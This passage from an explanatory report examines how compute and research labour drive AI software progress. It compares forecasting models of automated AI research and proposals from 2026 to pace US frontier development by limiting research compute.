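Companies with good researchers and relatively little compute offer a partial test of how much labour can achieve. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model with about 2.8 million hours of chip time. Meta used about 30.8 million hours, on more powerful chips, for the largest version of Llama 3.1. Josephson attributes DeepSeek's strong results to better algorithms but notes that the most important of them work best at scale. DeepSeek's training run was still large, though much smaller than Meta's.

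In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether companies can overcome a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Such a company could invent better methods faster than its rivals, copy their methods, or train its models on the outputs of theirs.

Epoch AI doubts that the first two would be enough. A shortage of compute encourages efficient methods, but richer companies can run more experiments, pay higher salaries and gain more from innovations whose benefits depend on scale. Copying can be quick, as when a small academic team came close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months. But richer companies can also copy published methods, and they keep improving while their rivals catch up.

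Training on a rival's outputs helps more, since it benefits the company that is behind. Epoch AI estimates that it could reduce the compute needed for broadly similar capabilities several-fold, though probably not tenfold. The gains shrink as the model trained on those outputs gets smaller. DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model scored 71.5 per cent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on R1's outputs scored 62.1 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 per cent.

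These companies' success therefore overstates what labour can achieve at fixed compute. Part of their progress comes from methods and model outputs that companies with much larger budgets paid for. If training compute stopped growing across the industry, the leading companies would have no larger model to learn from.

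## What do these returns imply for forecasts of software progress?

Forecasts of software progress differ mainly in how much they expect research labour to achieve when compute grows slowly or not at all. If compute drives nearly all progress, a shortage of chips delays advanced AI by years. If labour matters more, AI systems can speed up their own development, although a shortage of experiments may still limit the speed-up.

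### When compute is the only input

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to METR's time-horizon trend if AI companies could no longer add compute at the present rate. Their model leaves out labour, on the assumption that experiment compute is the main constraint on research. It has two equations:

time horizon = F(A · T)

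growth of A = δ · E^λ · A^(−β)

The first makes the time horizon depend on effective compute. The second is the law of motion with experiment compute as the only research input. When E grows steadily, A settles into growing λ/β times as fast as E. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, then

growth of time horizon = k · (1 + λ/β) · growth of compute

where k is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to effective compute. The growth of the time horizon is therefore proportional to the growth of compute.

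For example, suppose λ/β is 1. If a company triples its compute every year, A also triples and effective compute grows ninefold. If its compute grows only 1.7-fold a year, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale, A eventually slows to the same rate and effective compute grows threefold. The time horizon takes twice as long to double. Slower compute growth means both smaller training runs and fewer experiments to improve the company's software.

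This works only if k is constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that k is constant from the steady exponential growth of both OpenAI's compute and METR's time horizon until 2025. They also compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members share nearly the same training methods. A single value of k explained 91 per cent of the variation in time horizons that remained after allowing for model family and benchmark. This rose to 95 per cent when they corrected for an imperfect balance between model size and training data. However, they do not consider the test decisive. They estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and the gains levelled off somewhat at the top of the range.

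The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and then slows. The model predicts that AI systems will complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. For month-long tasks at 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. This delay is longer because AI systems reach any given task length later at 80 per cent reliability than at 50 per cent, so more of the necessary progress has to happen after the slowdown.

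An appendix adds labour to the model. With Ho and Whitfill's growth rates for OpenAI, a labour share of a third and a return to research of 1 in its formula, halving the growth of compute would reduce the growth of the time horizon to 56 per cent of its old rate, instead of the 50 per cent predicted without labour. If AI systems also made research labour grow tenfold a year, the time horizon would still grow at 75 per cent of its old rate. The forecast is therefore fairly robust if labour keeps growing only as fast as companies hire people, but not if AI systems supply most of it.

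METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that compute is no longer the only input that matters. Even if experiment compute grew fivefold in a year instead of the usual threefold, a model that leaves out labour would predict overall progress only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast (assuming λ is between 0.7 and 1 and software accounts for half of progress). That barely reaches the bottom of METR's range of 1.3 to 3.

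### From faster coding to better experiments

The AI Futures Project introduced the AI Futures Model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The model includes both compute and labour, and divides labour into coding and "research taste", which is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. In the model, AI systems first take over coding, then match the best human researchers' taste, and finally improve themselves without human help.

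The calculation starts with coding labour, L, which combines human programmers and AI agents. The model raises it to the power 0.5, the parallelisation penalty mentioned earlier, and raises experiment compute to the power 0.65, so ten times the compute counts as about 4.5 times. A CES function then combines the two:

experiment throughput = [w · (E^0.65)^ρ + (1 − w) · (L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Throughput is the rate at which the company completes experiments, relative to today. ρ is about −0.155, so coding labour and compute are mild complements. More coding labour can raise throughput at most 15-fold, which implies that w is about 0.66. With these values, the formula gives the following results.

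| Increase in one input | Throughput with more coding labour | Throughput with more experiment compute |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 2.0 | 6.1 |
| 10,000 times | 3.5 | 26 |
| 1,000,000 times | 5.2 | 81 |
| Unlimited | 15 | About 1,000 |

In the model, a company therefore gains much more from extra chips than from the same proportional increase in programmers. The parallelisation penalty accounts for part of the difference, since making programmers 100 times faster would help as much as having 10,000 times as many. Few of these values were measured directly. The AI Futures Project based the gain from extra compute on interviews and surveys, and describes many of the model's other parameters as intuitive guesses.

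The model then multiplies throughput by research taste, which determines how much the company learns from each experiment. This gives research effort R, which raises A through the law of motion. Higher A and larger training runs increase effective compute, which improves the AI systems' coding and taste.

Taste matters most once AI systems have taken over coding, because it lets a company learn more from the same number of experiments. If taste improves fast enough, progress can accelerate without more compute or further gains in coding, which the AI Futures Project calls a "taste-only singularity". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each doubling of A lets AI researchers learn 1.5 times as much from an experiment, while the growing difficulty of research slows progress by a factor of 1.4. The pace would then rise by about 7 per cent with every doubling. If researchers learned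 only 1.3 times as much, it would fall by about 7 per cent. In the model's simulations, progress from the level of the best human researchers to superintelligence sometimes takes months, and sometimes stalls until the company gets more compute.

This reliance on taste answers part of the usual objection about scarce experiments, but the uncertainty is now about taste itself, which researchers have hardly measured. Company records give some evidence of coding speed, but it is hard to tell how much of an experiment's value came from choosing it well and how much from luck. The model also leaves out the possibility that companies respond to the shortage of compute by doing research that needs fewer experiments. Eli Lifland expects companies with abundant AI labour to do this, which is partly why he raised his estimate of how fast progress would be after coding is automated.

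In December 2025, the model with Lifland's parameters gave a median date of late 2030 for full automation of coding. He moved his own median to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data. He put a 10 per cent chance on full automation by mid-2027 and a 10 per cent chance on it taking until after 2085. The new model predicted this milestone about three to five years later than the one behind *AI 2027*, largely because it used a lower estimate of how much AI systems speed up research before they fully automate coding, a change in assumptions that moved the forecast more than any new evidence had.

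### How the forecasts moved in 2026

In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts for full automation of coding substantially earlier. It also made smaller changes, including a new estimate of how much AI systems already add to coding labour. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two ways to predict when AI systems will fully automate coding. The original method extrapolated METR's time horizon, but nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation, or whether any finite one does.

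The new method they prefer extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that the uplift was 2, that the gain (the uplift minus 1) doubled every five months, and that full automation corresponded to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the gain must rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts full automation around May 2028.

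The doubling time is uncertain. In Anthropic's staff surveys, the uplift was 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4 with Claude Mythos Preview seven months later, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was more capable than expected from the previous trend. A doubling time of 3.5 months moves the date to late 2027. The two surveys are hard to compare because the first covered heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and gives a median, while the second gives a geometric mean.

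If an uplift of 20 means that programmers work 20 times as fast, the formula for throughput implies that research becomes only about 2.4 times as fast. Any larger effect on software progress has to come from better taste or more compute.

The third method extrapolates revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods share a model of how effective compute grows and the same people chose the parameters. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledge that they may have favoured values that supported their existing views.

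In the August update, new software also improves the model's AI researchers only after a training run, which lowered the chance of very fast progress after automation. Lifland partly offset this by raising his estimate of how much more the best researchers' taste achieves than the median researcher's, from 3.7-fold to 4-fold, and by expecting AI taste to improve faster. He based both changes on unpublished tests by P-Zero Research, whose preliminary results put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers.

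In August, the forecasts overall moved only slightly earlier. With Brendan Halstead's parameters, the model gave a 70 per cent chance that AI systems would fully automate coding by January 2030, but he thought this was overconfident and lowered his own estimate to 60 per cent. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

The November update changed the forecasts far more. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responded to METR's assessment of Anthropic. They calculated that AI help now made progress about 1.7 times as fast, a level that the *AI 2027* scenario had placed five months later. The forecasters count a superhuman AI researcher as having arrived once a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human team without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50 per cent chance that this would happen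 before 2029. In November, all of the forecasters expected it in 2027.

This is a large change to base mainly on one estimate from one company. If AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration throughout METR's range, it made progress from 1.24 to 2.6 times as fast. Outsiders can't narrow this range without the evidence that Anthropic withheld. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence."

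Other forecasters changed their forecasts less. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He also thinks that METR's report added little to what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their own pace, and that people who changed their minds in November should therefore have done so months earlier.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam doubts the trend itself, arguing that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show much shorter task horizons than METR's benchmark suggests. At 80 per cent reliability, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, which may explain how test scores could accelerate while research speeds up less. But Naam uses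 little or no data from Anthropic, the company METR studied, because Anthropic has released less detail.

### Whether acceleration would continue without more compute

METR measured the acceleration while Anthropic's compute was growing rapidly, so the result does not show that progress would keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips. In Davidson's formula, an r of 0.5 doubles the pace while compute keeps growing, but progress slows once compute stops growing. A forecast of runaway progress therefore needs evidence about how strong the feedback is, as well as evidence that AI has already sped up research.

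Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for progress to accelerate while human labour and compute stay fixed. A 1 per cent rise in A makes further improvements harder to find, which lowers the pace by β per cent. But it also makes AI systems more capable, and therefore better at research. The strength of this "core feedback loop" is the elasticity of capability with respect to A, multiplied by the elasticity of the pace with respect to capability. Progress accelerates if this product is greater than β.

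Cunningham and colleagues write the same condition in terms of the absolute amount of improvement each year, instead of the proportional pace. This adds 1 to each elasticity of the pace with respect to A, and the condition becomes

(1 − β) + product of the two elasticities > 1

If β is 1, the first term disappears and the product alone has to exceed 1, but if β is 0.5, a product above 0.5 is enough. In a loop with more steps, the product includes the elasticity of every step. Even full automation of research therefore does not guarantee acceleration, because a single elasticity near zero makes the product too small.

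Cunningham and colleagues estimate that software progress accelerates only if each additional ECI point raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Two of their other estimates, discussed above, lead to the same number. The first is an elasticity of capability with respect to training compute of about 6.5, which means that one more point takes about 1/6.5, or 15 per cent, more effective compute. The second is a return to research of 1, which means that when A rises by 15 per cent, a company needs 15 per cent more research effort to stop the pace falling.

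They estimate from engineers' reported uplift that each point has actually raised productivity by about 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents. Over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, 9 per cent a point multiplies productivity by about 4, whereas 15 per cent would multiply it by more than 9. By this estimate, progress is not yet self-sustaining.

Both numbers are very uncertain. The threshold is inversely proportional to the return to research, which could be anywhere from 0.35 to 2. At 2, the threshold would be about 8 per cent, and the present 9 per cent would already exceed it. At 0.35, it would be about 44 per cent.

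The 9 per cent figure relies on self-reports, so its meaning depends on what respondents had in mind. Anthropic's staff reported 12-fold productivity in October. If that came with a gain of 16 points, it amounts to 17 per cent a point, which is above the threshold. If it is equivalent to only a 3.5-fold gain in speed, as calculated earlier, it amounts to 8 per cent a point over the same 16 points. The actual gain in points was probably larger, which would lower both percentages. Engineers' uplift is also a gain in labour productivity, whereas the threshold applies to research as a whole. If experiment compute stays fixed and labour has half the weight, 9 per cent more productive labour adds only about 4.5 per cent to research effort.

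Forecasting is also harder because the return changes as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that it has been rising, so a past average may understate its current value. It could later fall if human labour, experiments or data become scarce. Feedback could also be strong for narrow skills, such as optimising AI training, without producing equally fast gains in other economically valuable work.

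### Doing more tasks and doing them more cheaply

Tadepalli divides the feedback into capability, the share of research tasks that AI systems can do, and efficiency, their output on those tasks per unit of inference compute. He holds human labour and inference compute fixed and finds that progress accelerates indefinitely only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough.

Greater efficiency is not enough by itself because the tasks that only people can do limit research output. If AI systems only become more capable, the company must spread the same AI labour over more tasks, which also limits output. Suppose the AI copies can do ten times as much work as the human staff. Total research output can never exceed 11 times that of the staff alone, and it reaches this limit once AI systems can do 91 per cent of the tasks. Learning to do the remaining 9 per cent raises output only if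 the copies also become more efficient.

Each condition takes the form of a return that must exceed 1:

efficiency return = λ · η / β

capability return = λ · μ / ((1 − σ) · β)

A 1 per cent rise in A increases output per unit of compute by η per cent and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do by μ per cent. Tadepalli's central value for σ, the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, is 0.61. At that value, a 1 per cent fall in the share of human-only tasks raises the limit on research output by about 2.6 per cent, because the same staff can concentrate on fewer tasks. Some human tasks always remain in this model, but their share can shrink quickly enough that they never stop progress from accelerating.

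Tadepalli estimates the growth of capability by combining METR's time-horizon trend with the distribution of how long tasks take people. He assumes that the number of tasks above a given length falls as a power of that length. For instance, if tasks of 16 hours or more were a quarter as common as tasks of one hour or more (an invented ratio), each doubling of the time horizon would remove about 29 per cent of the tasks that AI systems still can't do. He takes the growth of efficiency from published estimates and compares both growth rates with the growth of research inputs.

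His central estimates are a capability return of 3.45 (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and an efficiency return of 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Given these intervals, either condition could fail. Acceleration occurs in 49 per cent of his simulations, but he warns against treating this as a precise probability. The simulations reflect only uncertainty in the inputs, not the chance that the model itself is wrong.

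Efficiency is the lower of the two returns in 80 per cent of the simulations. With a return of exactly 1.07, acceleration would also be slow, since Tadepalli's formula implies that doubling cumulative research would eventually raise the pace by only about 5 per cent. With a return of 0.45 the pace would fall by about a third, and with 2.52 it would nearly triple. The rate of efficiency progress is the most important unknown. Knowing it alone would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether acceleration occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24 per cent. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates accelerates indefinitely, compared with 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth.

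The model omits experiment compute, so it may overstate how easily progress accelerates. If research effort were a Cobb–Douglas combination of labour and fixed experiment compute, with half the weight on compute, both returns would fall by half. The capability return would still be about 1.7, but the efficiency return would be about 0.5, well below the threshold. If labour and experiments were complements, fixed compute would eventually stop the acceleration. However, better software may reduce the compute each experiment needs, which would offset some or all of this effect. The model also omits training compute, so it doesn't account for algorithms that need larger training runs to work well.

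Cunningham and colleagues published their estimates in September and Tadepalli published his in October, so neither used METR's November finding. Faster progress would not necessarily raise Tadepalli's estimates of returns, because he divides progress by the growth of research inputs. If AI labour grew as fast as the results, his estimates could stay the same or fall.

### Growing, fixed and reduced compute

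All of these models allow progress to continue while compute grows, even if the feedback from AI labour is weak, but their predictions differ if compute is fixed. Whitfill and colleagues' formula predicts that time horizons eventually stop growing, although the law of motion behind it allows software to keep improving ever more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues' estimates also suggest that progress would slow at the present strength of the feedback, while Tadepalli's central estimates imply that it would gradually accelerate.

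In the AI Futures Model, the delay from halting compute growth depends greatly on when the halt happens. With Kokotajlo's parameters from before the August update, the model predicted full automation of coding in 2030 and superintelligence 1.3 years later. One of the model's developers tried stopping the growth of training and experiment compute at the start of 2027. This delayed automation of coding to 2039, and superintelligence took well over five more years. Stopping the growth at the start of 2029 instead delayed automation only to March 2031, though superintelligence still took about four more years.

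An early stop matters more because the company keeps its existing chips but misses the additional ones it would have bought, and this shortage builds up over time. By 2029, AI systems in the model are already close to automating coding, so a shortage that starts then has little time to delay it.

By contrast, a cut in research compute has an immediate effect that can fade. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* that the US government could require AI companies to use at least 70 per cent of their compute for serving outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research. That would leave 5 per cent for research and training to increase capabilities. The companies would have to publish nearly all of the safety research, so they would gain little from using that compute to improve their own models. The proposal's calculation assumes that the safety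 research contributes as much to capabilities as another 5 per cent of compute for capabilities work would.

This would be a larger cut than the fivefold one in Greenblatt's example. Anthropic spent at least 66 per cent of its compute budget on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, and going from 66 to 10 per cent is a 6.6-fold cut. Software progress would be about 2.3 times slower with a human staff, using Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45, and about 4.1 times slower with full automation, using his exponent of 0.75. Training runs would also be smaller. However, research compute could still grow as total compute grew, because the limit applies only to its share. If total compute tripled every year, research compute would return to its earlier level in about 1.7 years.

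The AI Futures Project recognises that a constant share would add most of the extra time while capabilities are still fairly low, but it would prefer to slow progress later, when the risks are greater. It therefore suggests measuring capabilities and adjusting the shares as capabilities rise. It published a further proposal for this kind of policy, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, on 18 November 2026.

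Another option in the August document restricts AI labour instead of compute, by letting companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research. If ECI scores rise by 15 points a year, these models would be about 11 points behind the newest ones. The same inference compute would then supply between a fifth and a thirtieth as much research labour, according to the trade-off between quality and quantity that Cunningham and colleagues use, which rests on old evidence. The rule would matter most if AI labour greatly speeds up research, and companies would lose little by following it if experiments are the main constraint.

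The strictest option would require companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers for a time. Even then, people could keep making existing models cheaper to run, because some software progress depends much more on labour than on experiments.

Cutting compute could also reduce US companies' lead over Chinese ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the lead would shrink less than people expect, because each step in capability requires multiplying compute. Given the elasticity of 6.5, a training run with 6.6 times less compute would lower a model's score by about 12 ECI points, or roughly ten months of progress at 15 points a year. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow US advances so closely. A US slowdown would leave them with less to copy,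 so US companies could lose ten months of progress and still keep their lead.

The four models ask different questions, so their findings do not directly contradict one another.

| Model | Compute | Labour | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | Drives all progress, and grows more slowly after about 2028 | Left out of the main model | AI systems complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029; at 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years |
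| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | Keeps growing; experiment compute and coding labour are mild complements | Coding labour can raise throughput at most 15-fold; better taste makes each experiment more useful | In December 2025, Lifland's median for full automation of coding was mid-2032; in November 2026, the forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Fixed when testing for self-sustaining acceleration | People and AI systems; more capable systems contribute more | Acceleration needs a 15 per cent gain in research productivity per ECI point, compared with about 9 per cent so far |
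| Tadepalli | Fixed inference compute; experiment and training compute left out | AI systems do a growing share of complementary tasks, and people do the rest | Returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency; acceleration in 49 per cent of simulations |
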